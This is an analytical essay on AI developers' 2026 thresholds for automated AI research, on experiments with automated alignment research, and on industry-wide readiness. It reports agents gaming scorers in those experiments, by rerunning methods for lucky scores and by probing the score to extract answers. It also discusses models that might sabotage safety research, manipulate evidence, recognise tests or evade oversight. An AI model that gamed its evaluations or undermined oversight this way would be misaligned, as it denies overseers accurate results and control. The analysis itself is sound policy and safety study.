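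*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could fix ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and obedience to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and receive a score. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed. A separate evaluator disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

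The winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each on the same problems. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Anthropic's figures for deception, 85% for the agents and 20% for people, are the most striking comparison but also the most misleading. The figure for people is an average over six researchers' methods, while the agents' figure reflects the best of more than 150 attempts per run. Anthropic also says the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human method, which puts the best human method at roughly two thirds of the gap. People also could not test and revise their ideas, so neither Anthropic nor Chen and colleagues treat this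 as a direct comparison.

Even so, an agent cost only about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a human researcher. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, not including chips, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

The agents' methods also worked on an unseen benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks. Another version of the study has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which describes the result better.

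The last test in the August study came closest to the way companies would use automated safety research. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent's best method closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The method needed only about 2,400 training examples. However, the agent chose its methods by their scores on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, which probably inflates that figure.

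### What the experiments leave unmeasured

Together these results are strong evidence that AI can speed up some safety research. They do not measure how much faster a company can cover a new level of capability, and the argument for moving the threshold depends on that. AI can beat people on a benchmark without doubling the speed of safety work, and the disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that success on a benchmark may not carry over to a product.

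The experiments also suggest that people are becoming less important for proposing methods. Wen and colleagues found that agents did much better when people started each one in a different broad direction. But in the August study, which used a newer model, 30 runs that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 that began without one. People still built the tests, and Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main constraint on alignment research.

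Work that can't be scored well automatically therefore limits the total speed-up, much as calendar-bound work does. If it takes up five of the ten months in the earlier example, safety work still takes five months even if AI finishes everything else instantly. At triple speed, capability growth arrives in four months, so safety work is late. For safety to keep up, AI would have to do at least 60% of the work instantly.

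### Results that are hard to check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that there is no good way to score many tasks in safety research. A capability researcher can train a model, test it and see whether it has improved. But an alignment researcher who wants to know whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance to do serious harm can't safely give it that chance. The researcher has to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far it applies.

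Human judgement about alignment may be systematically wrong. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether", until experiments and better theories changed their minds. Science usually recovers from such mistakes because later results expose them, but in alignment a company may discover the mistake only after it has deployed a dangerous model.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make these errors harder to find. Training rewards models for work that looks correct to people, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people miss. Models may also make mistakes that no person would. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that the test is for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal.

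Even sound results can add up to a false conclusion. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its next model is scheming, and then ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If they all depend on one shared assumption and so count as only one paper, it falls only to 33%. Agents that are copies of the same model are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can produce many papers.

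This is a serious problem for a relative-speed threshold. The company would overestimate the range of systems its safety work covers, so the threshold would not trigger when safety had fallen behind.

Chen and colleagues offer a partial reply. They chose failures that researchers can already measure, so fixes can be judged by a benchmark instead of a person's impression. They also hid one benchmark from the agents and used monitors to look for cheating. The monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, most of them for rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. In the earlier study by Wen and colleagues, agents extracted correct answers by submitting each possible answer and watching how the score changed, which the researchers had not foreseen.

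This supports automating the easily measured part of the work, which would also free people for the rest, as Wen and colleagues hope. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that apparently simple tasks contain many judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to present the results. They see two ways to make progress on the harder tasks. Researchers could train agents on related problems with known answers and hope the skill carries over, or break the hard problems into pieces that people can judge. Neither approach is ready or yet deals well with evidence that shares hidden assumptions.

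The models doing the research may also be untrustworthy, in which case they could sabotage it.

### Safety gains that are really capability gains

A company may also count ordinary capability progress as safety progress, which Richard Ren and co-authors called "safetywashing" in a 2024 paper. They compared safety benchmark scores with general capability across dozens of models and found that many of the safety scores rose with capability and with the amount of computing power used in training. If a threshold counted these gains as safety progress, a company could qualify to speed up its research just by building more capable models.

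Ren and co-authors recommended measuring safety properties that researchers can separate from general capability. The August study partly does this. Its agents could not copy a stronger model, and each method had only about half an hour of training on one chip, so a large increase in general ability is unlikely to explain the improvements. However, Chen and colleagues tested capabilities mainly to check that the methods did not damage them, and the tests covered only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

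Capability gains don't always improve safety, either. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents trained models on a task that did not mention safety. Seven of the resulting models gave less useful help with harmful requests than the base model did. The other three gave more, scoring between 31.4 and 43.6 against the base model's 16.9 on a scale where lower is safer. But the base model refused only 61% of the harmful requests, and its score was low partly because its other answers were seldom useful. A model can therefore appear to become less safe simply by becoming more competent, which is the opposite of the error Ren and co-authors described.

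The overlap also makes it hard to separate research by its purpose, since two teams could run the same experiment for different reasons. A method that lets a weak teacher bring out a strong student's full ability might help people supervise superintelligence, but it could equally help a company train a more capable model when good training data is scarce.

### Computing power for safety

A company that can use AI to speed up safety research won't necessarily do so. Chips running safety experiments can't be used at the same time to train the next product, and OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get computing power despite the company's public promise to provide it.

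The recent experiments show that safety research on small problems can be done at low cost. But Chen and colleagues expect progress on alignment to become slower than progress on capabilities, because harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked on something for days. If each attempt needed two days on a chip instead of half an hour, five agents with one chip each would complete five attempts in 48 hours, compared with roughly 150 in the August study. Companies could buy more chips, but safety research would have to compete with capability research for each additional one.

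Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, doubts that AI assistance will be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he calls the companies' plans for it "nebulous". Even with these plans, he and his colleagues don't expect that within a year or two anyone will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence. On this view, faster safety research is welcome but doesn't justify companies going faster themselves.

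### Crediting safety gains

The most direct way to build this argument into a threshold would be to divide a company's capability speed-up by its demonstrated safety speed-up and compare the result with the limit. The speed multiples that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted in 2024 and 2025 did not include this adjustment.

A credit for faster safety research has to use the right limit. In the example, safety work normally takes 10 of the 12 months available, so the limit would have to be 1.2 (12 ÷ 10). If capability research runs at three times its normal speed and safety research at twice, the ratio is 1.5. A limit of 2 would allow this, although the safety work would be a month late at every step. A company whose safety work normally took only six months could use a limit of 2. To set the limit, a company therefore has to know how much spare time its safety work had to begin with, and it also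 has to measure progress in safety.

Outside evaluators could make a credit harder to game by running tests that the company and its agents had never seen, as Chen and colleagues did on a small scale with their hidden benchmark. The credit would still reflect only failures that somebody had written a test for, so a company could earn it by improving its score on sycophancy even if the danger lay in a failure that nobody had yet discovered.

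### Exempting safety uses

An exemption is a more modest change than moving the threshold. It lets safety research continue after a company has crossed the threshold, as OpenAI's first framework did in 2023.

Anthropic's promises of November 2026 included a version of this idea. Häggström (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days with a similar restriction. As worded, neither rule forbids using the new model for safety research during the wait, so the safety team would briefly have the better tool to itself.

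The benefit depends on how much the safety team can do with that time. In the example where safety work is a month late, a 14-day wait would not close the gap even if all capability research stopped. Capability research would continue, because the company could keep using its previous model. With an exemption, the company does not have to measure safety progress, but somebody still has to decide whether an experiment is for safety, and the weak-to-strong research shows how easily an experiment could serve both safety and capability.

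### Requiring a share of AI labour

A rule could instead require a company to devote a certain share of its AI labour or computing power to safety. OpenAI's 20% pledge was a voluntary version of this, but it was not tied to a speed threshold. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) called for detailed plans to use automated systems for safety, but did not specify a share. It also recommended board-approved limits on AI-driven research acceleration, with oversight requirements that increase as AI speeds up research.

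Auditors can check whether a company devotes a required share of its chips and hours to safety research more easily than they can judge whether a model has become safer, which a credit would require them to do. A company could still relabel capability research as safety research, particularly where the two overlap. It could also meet the requirement by producing thousands of safety papers that nobody has time to check.

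The right share of AI labour for safety research would also change. If a company's AI labour triples and safety keeps the same share, safety research gets triple the labour. But if its results arrive only twice as fast, because people have to check them or the experiments take longer, safety work in the example is still a month late. The company would have to keep raising the share until the results caught up, and it would need a measure of the results to know when to stop.

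## Anthropic and Google rewrite their thresholds, February to July 2026

Anthropic and Google both revised their frameworks in 2026, and each kept a threshold based on the speed of AI progress. Neither added a credit for faster safety research or required that a share of AI labour go to it. Google left the wording of its threshold unchanged, while Anthropic published three different definitions in under five months.

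### February: one sentence with two readings

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two thresholds for automated research. A model would cross the lower one by automating the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had no entry-level threshold.

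Anthropic kept much of the response that the old threshold triggered, although a sceptic could say it removed the threshold just as its models reached it. The old policy required Anthropic to make an affirmative case about the risks of misaligned models once a model crossed the threshold. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Version 3.0 also had a separate threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage and so make a later catastrophe much more likely. Whether a system reaches that threshold depends on its abilities, how heavily people rely on it and how much access it has, not on the speed of research.

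The remaining research threshold covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because a speed-up there could quickly lead to the other dangers. A model would cross the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

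This kept the old baseline but no longer gave a figure for growth in effective compute. Readers told Anthropic that the language needed clarifying, and the company acknowledged that the sentence could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which AI capabilities improve or that it doubles researchers' productivity.

### April: replacing the staff or doubling the pace

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) based its threshold on the rate of improvement in capabilities and provided a second way to cross it.

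Anthropic's models would cross the threshold by the replacement route if they could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, for example, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would qualify. The test does not depend on speed, so models could meet it while AI progress continued at its usual rate and without Anthropic replacing anybody.

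The acceleration route has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, so that the trend could lead to further acceleration if it continued.

The policy's example of a doubling is the rise from ninefold to 81-fold growth described earlier. If computing power triples as usual, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, rather than the usual three times, to reach 81-fold growth. That is three years' worth of algorithmic improvement in one year, so AI has to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the pace of AI progress overall.

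Doubling researchers' productivity would do much less. Even if it doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms would become nine times as efficient in a year and effective compute would grow 27-fold, which is only 1.5 times the baseline rate. The real effect would probably be smaller because, as Anthropic notes, doubling research inputs doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. The threshold is therefore considerably harder to meet under the reading Anthropic chose than under the one it rejected. On its website, the company described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy's substance, though in the policy's changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the definition.

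Anthropic also replaced its 2018–2024 baseline with the progress it would expect without AI's help. This baseline is better suited to isolating AI's contribution, but nobody can observe how fast research would be going in 2026 without AI tools. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could assume that progress would have been fast anyway.

### July: a second baseline

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, added a comparison with an observed rate of progress to the one with an estimated rate. To meet the threshold, progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has observed without such help. A footnote defines "extended" as at least three model generations.

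| Version | What has to happen | Baseline | Outlook for further acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February | A model could fit two years of progress into one | 2018–2024 | Not mentioned |
| 3.1, April | Progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation | The expected rate without significant help from AI | The trend "could lead to" more |
| 3.4, July | The same | The expected rate and the fastest sustained past rate, both without significant help from AI | The trend "seems likely to lead to" more |

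Both July changes make the acceleration route harder to meet. Suppose Anthropic would expect ninefold growth this year without AI, but had once sustained 16-fold growth over three generations. Progress would then have to reach 256-fold (16 × 16), about 2.5 times the expected exponential rate, instead of 81-fold (9 × 9). The three-generation rule limits this increase because a single large jump between two models doesn't count as a sustained rate.

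The new baseline also excludes any period in which AI contributed significantly, so the acceleration being measured is not part of the baseline. Someone still has to decide when that period began, because the policy gives no date or test for it.

In response to questions, Anthropic wrote in the changelog that the threshold would not be crossed if AI progress were constant or slowing, even if it were still dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools. The threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and if other causes kept slowing progress enough to offset the gains from AI, there could be a strong argument that the trend would continue instead of accelerating. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

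### Three cases

Three invented cases show how the wording works. All of them start from the ninefold baseline.

In the first, AI doubles the pace. Computing power triples as usual and AI helps to produce three years' worth of algorithmic improvements, so effective compute grows 81-fold. This crosses the July threshold if Anthropic also thinks more acceleration is likely. But if AI had taken over all the programming and could speed up nothing else, progress might stay at twice its old rate indefinitely. On a strict reading of the July text, Anthropic could then continue at that rate for years without crossing the threshold.

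In the second case, chips double the pace. Computing power grows 27-fold, algorithms improve threefold as usual, and effective compute again grows 81-fold. This doesn't cross the threshold, because the rate Anthropic would expect without AI already includes the new chips, so actual progress is no faster than expected. The policy also lists computing power among the causes that don't count. Anthropic's 2024 test, by contrast, counted growth from any source. In practice, a company can use new chips to run more AI researchers, and it would then be hard to say which had caused the acceleration.

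In the third case, AI offsets a slowdown. A chip shortage would have reduced the year's growth to threefold, but help from AI keeps it at ninefold. Growing ninefold means tripling twice, so progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. This would arguably have crossed the April threshold, whose only baseline was progress without AI, but it does not cross the July threshold, because the pace is no faster than before.

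Anthropic's ruling on this case is sensible if the slowdown lasts, but chip shortages end. If AI still doubled whatever the pace would otherwise be, the end of the shortage would raise growth from ninefold to 81-fold without any change in the models. Anthropic could count that as expected acceleration and consider the threshold crossed in advance, but only if it foresaw the end of the shortage.

### The same cases under a relative test

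Under the level test, which compares capability with what safety work covers, neither the pace nor its cause affects the result.

| Case | Anthropic, April | Anthropic, July | Level test, safeguards ready | Level test, safeguards not ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the pace | Crossed | Crossed, if more acceleration is likely | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Chips double the pace | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed |
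| AI offsets a slowdown | Arguably crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed |

The July threshold and the level test give different results in three of the six combinations. A company whose AI has doubled the pace crosses the threshold even if its safeguards are ready. A company whose safeguards are not ready stays below the threshold both when chips double the pace and when AI offsets a slowdown.

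The pace of progress affects how likely safeguards are to be ready in time. Suppose the safeguards needed for a year of normal progress take nine months to build. If AI only offsets a slowdown, so that progress stays at its normal pace, the safeguards are ready three months early. If the pace doubles, the same progress takes six months and the safeguards are three months late, unless safety work also becomes 50% faster. AI that is good enough to double the pace of research might speed up safety work that much. A larger supply of chips doesn't do so automatically, because the company may use them all for capability research. Anthropic's threshold exempts a doubling caused by more chips, which could be the kind that safety work is less likely to keep up with.

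The best defence of the exemption is that growth from chips depends on money and factories, whereas growth from automated research can drive further growth. A doubling caused by AI may be followed by a tripling a few months later. If so, the threshold is useful as a warning about future speed, but much less useful as a sign of whether safety work is keeping up now. Each revision in 2026 moved the threshold further towards forecasting recursive self-improvement.

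Anthropic's policy partly covers a company whose pace is steady but whose safeguards are inadequate. The sabotage threshold addresses the danger that misaligned systems will interfere with their successors, whatever the pace of progress. The replacement route does the same once AI can do everything the research staff do. Neither would help much if the inadequate safeguards were, for example, the company's defences against outside thieves.

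### Google keeps its wording and changes the rest

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), dated April 17, defines its two AI research levels exactly as Version 3.0 (2025) did seven months earlier. One requires that a model's use has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The other requires full automation of "any team" that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

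Google's single sentence on acceleration leads to the same result as Anthropic's July text in all three cases. A doubling caused by chips doesn't count because it doesn't result from using the model, and AI that offsets a slowdown doesn't count because the pace hasn't risen above historical rates. A one-off doubling would probably count, since Google doesn't require a prediction of further acceleration. But Google sets no number, so it alone decides whether 1.5 times the old pace is "substantial".

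Google's automation level is hard to compare with Anthropic's replacement route. Google's cost limit is stricter, since Anthropic would count models that cost five times as much as its staff. But Google's phrase "any team" could mean every team or just one. If automating one small team is enough, Google's level would come long before Anthropic's.

In both versions, Google says it is concerned that poorly managed research abilities may reduce "society's overall ability to manage AI risks". Neither level includes a measure of that ability, such as how quickly regulators respond or how well hospitals and power companies can withstand attacks.

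The substantial changes in version 3.1 concern misalignment and the use of models inside Google. Version 3.0 had included two levels for models able to undermine human control, but only as illustrations, with no criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 makes the lower one a "tracked capability level", Google's category for significant but less than severe dangers. A model reaches this level if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google must then periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from using the model internally. Version 3.1 has no equivalent of the higher level, at which even monitoring a model's written reasoning would no longer be enough. In 2025, Google had listed responses to that level as future work.

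Version 3.0 required a safety case before "large scale" internal deployment of a model that had reached either research level. Version 3.1 requires one before "high-risk" internal deployment, and the glossary gives automating AI research as an example. The new wording fits the danger better, because a few employees with a very capable agent might accelerate research without any large-scale deployment.

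But it creates a timing problem, because a model reaches the acceleration level only after developers have used it to speed up AI progress. By then, the model may already be in the kind of internal use that requires a safety case first. Google's alert thresholds, which are set slightly below its capability levels, may catch some of these models. Google may also test more often or move the thresholds if "the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". That clause, which was also in version 3.0, is closer to a relative-speed test than either research level is, because it compares the pace of progress with the time available to notice a danger. However, it protects only the testing schedule, and a company can test on time while its safeguards are still years away.

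### What crossing a Google level requires

Google did not change the security levels it recommends for the two research levels. It recommends a lower one for acceleration than for full automation because it expects the speed-up to come from building models into a company's working methods, and a thief who stole the weights would not get those methods. But Google can accept less security than it recommends, for example if its security matches what other developers apply to similar models.

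The safety case has to show that Google has reduced the severe risks of a deployment to an acceptable level. Google may decide on the particular safeguards only when a model reaches the capability level, since it can't always anticipate what models beyond the current frontier will need. That is realistic, but it gives up some of the advantage of an if-then commitment, and the period just after research accelerates substantially is a bad time to start designing safeguards.

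Google still does not need an approved safety case for further development. It could therefore find its safeguards inadequate, keep the model out of high-risk use and continue training its successor. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the update an improvement overall, but criticised the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

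### Anthropic's move from lists of controls to arguments

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could deploy or store a model that had passed a capability threshold only if the required safeguards were in place and a further assessment had confirmed that they were enough. For future models, the 2026 policy describes the argument a developer should be able to make and the people or systems that argument should cover. This replaces specific lists of controls, which Anthropic now considers "overly rigid".

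For automated research, that argument has three parts. First, a developer should show that using the models or stealing their weights would not make any outside user or group, including one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly at RAND's level 4. Second, the developer should show that its own staff can't use the models to cause catastrophic harm, even if they are malicious and have the highest level of access. The controls would have to apply even to the chief executive. Third, the developer should show that the models have not acquired dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

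The AI systems being assessed may produce the evidence for these claims. Anthropic warns that by this stage AI could be doing much of the research behind a risk assessment and might be good at deception, so the developer should check whether AI has manipulated key evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows roughly what such an argument looks like. The company bases its assessment of the danger from misaligned models on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Other claims concern whether Anthropic's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe anyway. One limitation the company lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is a useful check on the reasoning but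 weak evidence that Claude is trustworthy.

An argument has advantages over a list of controls. A developer that has installed every control on a list may still be unsafe because the list left something out, a problem Amodei raised about fixed requirements in legislation. A developer that has to make an argument must address whatever danger is present, and better safety research can strengthen its case. This is in effect a level test, since it depends on whether safety work covers the capabilities the developer has.

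The disadvantage is that people can disagree about whether an argument is strong, and a weak argument is harder to prove than a missing control. Anthropic acknowledges that actors may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. In its February report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had a similar complaint about the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that Anthropic in effect conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

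Arguments that rely on the limits of what models can do also weaken as models improve, and Anthropic expects early arguments about sabotage to rely heavily on those limits. If capabilities advance twice as fast, these arguments hold for half as long. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. At the baseline rate of ninefold growth a year, effective compute grows threefold in six months. At twice the rate of progress it grows ninefold in that time, more than double the fourfold increase that used to require a full assessment. The company partly makes up for this by publishing extra analyses between reports, for instance within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

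### How much of the response is binding

The policy's table lists Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry in separate columns, and the strong argument is in the industry column. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally, though it makes some promises that depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic's own plans for automated research are more modest. They include ambitious research projects on security, comprehensive logs of all critical AI development that AI can search for signs of trouble, regular alignment assessments, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bug hunters do. These would improve readiness, and Anthropic doesn't wait for the threshold to start them. It had launched the security projects by April. But a company could do all of this and still be unable to show that its models were safe.

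The firmest consequence of crossing the threshold is outside review. If a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold, and the public version leaves out important information, at least one independent reviewer must examine the report. The reviewer sees a version with few or no redactions and publishes comments, including any disagreements, but cannot veto anything. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what happens next, although the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report that relies heavily on comparisons with other developers' risks.

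Safety readiness therefore now plays a much larger part in the response, but mainly as something to assess and publish. Regular Risk Reports are an important improvement on a pure speed trigger, because Anthropic must discuss the remaining risk whether or not research has accelerated. If its safeguards fell behind while research moved at an ordinary pace, as in Case B, a candid report would reveal it. Neither the report nor the threshold would by itself require the company to slow down.

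The required argument also doesn't cover rapid disruptions of the global balance of power, which are part of the reason for the threshold. A developer could secure its models against thieves, insiders and misalignment and still gain an enormous lead over everyone else by using them as intended.

### The threshold after July

Version 3.4 was still the current policy when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, and the company had already applied it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 stock-market filing in which Anthropic said it had "met this threshold based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The words "observe or expect" allowed Anthropic to declare the threshold met before observing a doubling. On November 9, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though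 this assessment is uncertain".

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. But they leave a gap in the policy, because the rule on outside review applies to models. If a company crosses the threshold because of its expected pace, but no existing model has crossed it, it is unclear which Risk Report the rule covers.

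Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November. The company gave a relative reason, that safety and security measures should keep up with development. Its policy allows it to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but the research threshold alone does not require it to. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a company roadmap from October that treats the speed of research as a policy question separate from the safeguards on individual models.

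OpenAI's fivefold threshold comes from version 2 of its framework, published in April 2025, which the company was rewriting by August 2026.

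## One developer's readiness or the whole industry's, 2026

A relative-speed threshold compares AI capabilities with safety readiness, so whoever sets it has to decide whose readiness counts. A careful company may have good safeguards for its own models while a rival runs equally capable ones with hardly any. Governments, hospitals and banks may be unprepared for either company's models. The careful company's progress can also lead rivals to cut safety work to keep up.

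On the scale from the earlier illustration, suppose company A's capability stands at 120 and its safety work covers systems up to 130, while company B's capability stands at 115 and its safety work covers systems only up to 105. A's safety coverage is 10 points ahead of its capability, while B's is 10 points behind. A can continue if its threshold depends only on its own readiness. But if the threshold depends on ecosystem readiness, meaning readiness across all relevant developers, governments and defenders, A has crossed it because of B's shortfall.

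However, a pause at A would not improve B's safeguards. If B gains 10 points a year, it overtakes A after six months, and the company with the worse safeguards then has the world's most capable system. Anthropic gave a version of this argument in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI noted that version 3.0 removed this language. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit if all showed restraint, but anyone who did so alone would lose out.

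The total danger depends on what every leading developer does. Anthropic argued that if one of them paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine, in a remark quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

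The argument assumes that a company that pauses falls behind, which is plausible for a long pause. It also assumes that this makes the world less safe, which is harder to establish. The company would have to be more careful than its rivals and need to be at the frontier to do its safety work. Much of the automated alignment research described earlier used small open models, which a company could study even if it were well behind its rivals. But the test on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 required access to an advanced model before its release.

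Anthropic still commits on its own to maintaining its current security, but security that would stop a state from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

Anthropic's old promise already let it lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without equivalent protections. But GovAI notes that the default has changed from strong safeguards to weaker ones, which Anthropic now strengthens if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, because that uncertainty now leaves the weaker safeguards in place instead of the strong ones.

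GovAI reacted rather negatively at first but became more positive overall. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception. Using the exception would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. GovAI preferred a third option, dropping the promise openly and publishing more about the risks. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Any threshold that forces a company to stop has this problem if the company decides when it has crossed it.

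GovAI's main concern was that, without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks. It also argued that a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to deal with the collective action problem. A report justifying deployment despite a risk it calls unacceptable is unlikely to have that effect. The collective action argument treats the behaviour of rivals and governments as fixed, so it is weaker if a pause can change what they do.

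### When Anthropic still has to wait

An appendix to the policy describes three scenarios in which competitors' behaviour affects what Anthropic must do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

In the first scenario, Anthropic has developed such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Without one, it must delay development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

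In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have a highly capable model can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can.

In the third, a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't necessarily have to delay anything.

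These scenarios leave out an important case, in which competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless.

| Situation once Anthropic has a highly capable model | Does Anthropic have to delay? |
|---|---|
| No competitor is close | Yes, until it has a strong argument or loses its lead |
| Competitors are close and all have strong arguments | Yes, until it matches them |
| Competitors are close and one has no strong argument | No |
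| Anthropic can't tell which of these applies | It uses its best judgement |

The third row is probably the most likely. In February, METR found that even Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research, so strong evidence that every competitor can do better will be hard to find. The duty to delay no longer applies if even one competitor is careless.

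Anthropic's rule therefore does the opposite of a threshold based on ecosystem readiness, which would require more caution when other developers were unready. Under the appendix, Anthropic must delay when the others are ready or far behind, but may continue when a close competitor is not ready.

The first scenario also limits how long a delay can last. Suppose Anthropic has a six-month lead and needs nine months to finish its safeguards. It would wait about six months and could then continue with the safeguards three months from completion. If AI doubled the speed of the nearest competitor's research, the lead would disappear after three months, when the safeguards would still need six more.

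The first two scenarios apply only to highly capable models, so they depend on a threshold that mostly measures speed. A company whose safeguards fell behind while research moved at its ordinary pace, as in Case B, would have no duty to delay under either scenario. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and its November pause on releases suggests that it meant this.

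### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that one company adds, given what others are already doing. Anthropic takes on extra duties if it concludes that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small. Its Risk Report must then:

- compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors;
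- explain how the comparison affected its assessment;
- set out any benefits of keeping its models or advancing further;
- describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is limited. This is useful because it stops the company from presenting a small share of a large danger as a small danger. But the policy doesn't set an absolute level of risk at which Anthropic has to stop.

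An invented example shows how marginal reasoning can go wrong. Suppose five companies offer models that could help someone build a weapon, none has good safeguards, and together the models create a 5% chance of disaster. An attacker needs only one model, so if one company fixes its safeguards, the attacker uses another's and the chance stays at about 5%. Each of the five can truthfully report that its marginal risk is close to zero, although the danger would nearly disappear if all of them fixed their safeguards.

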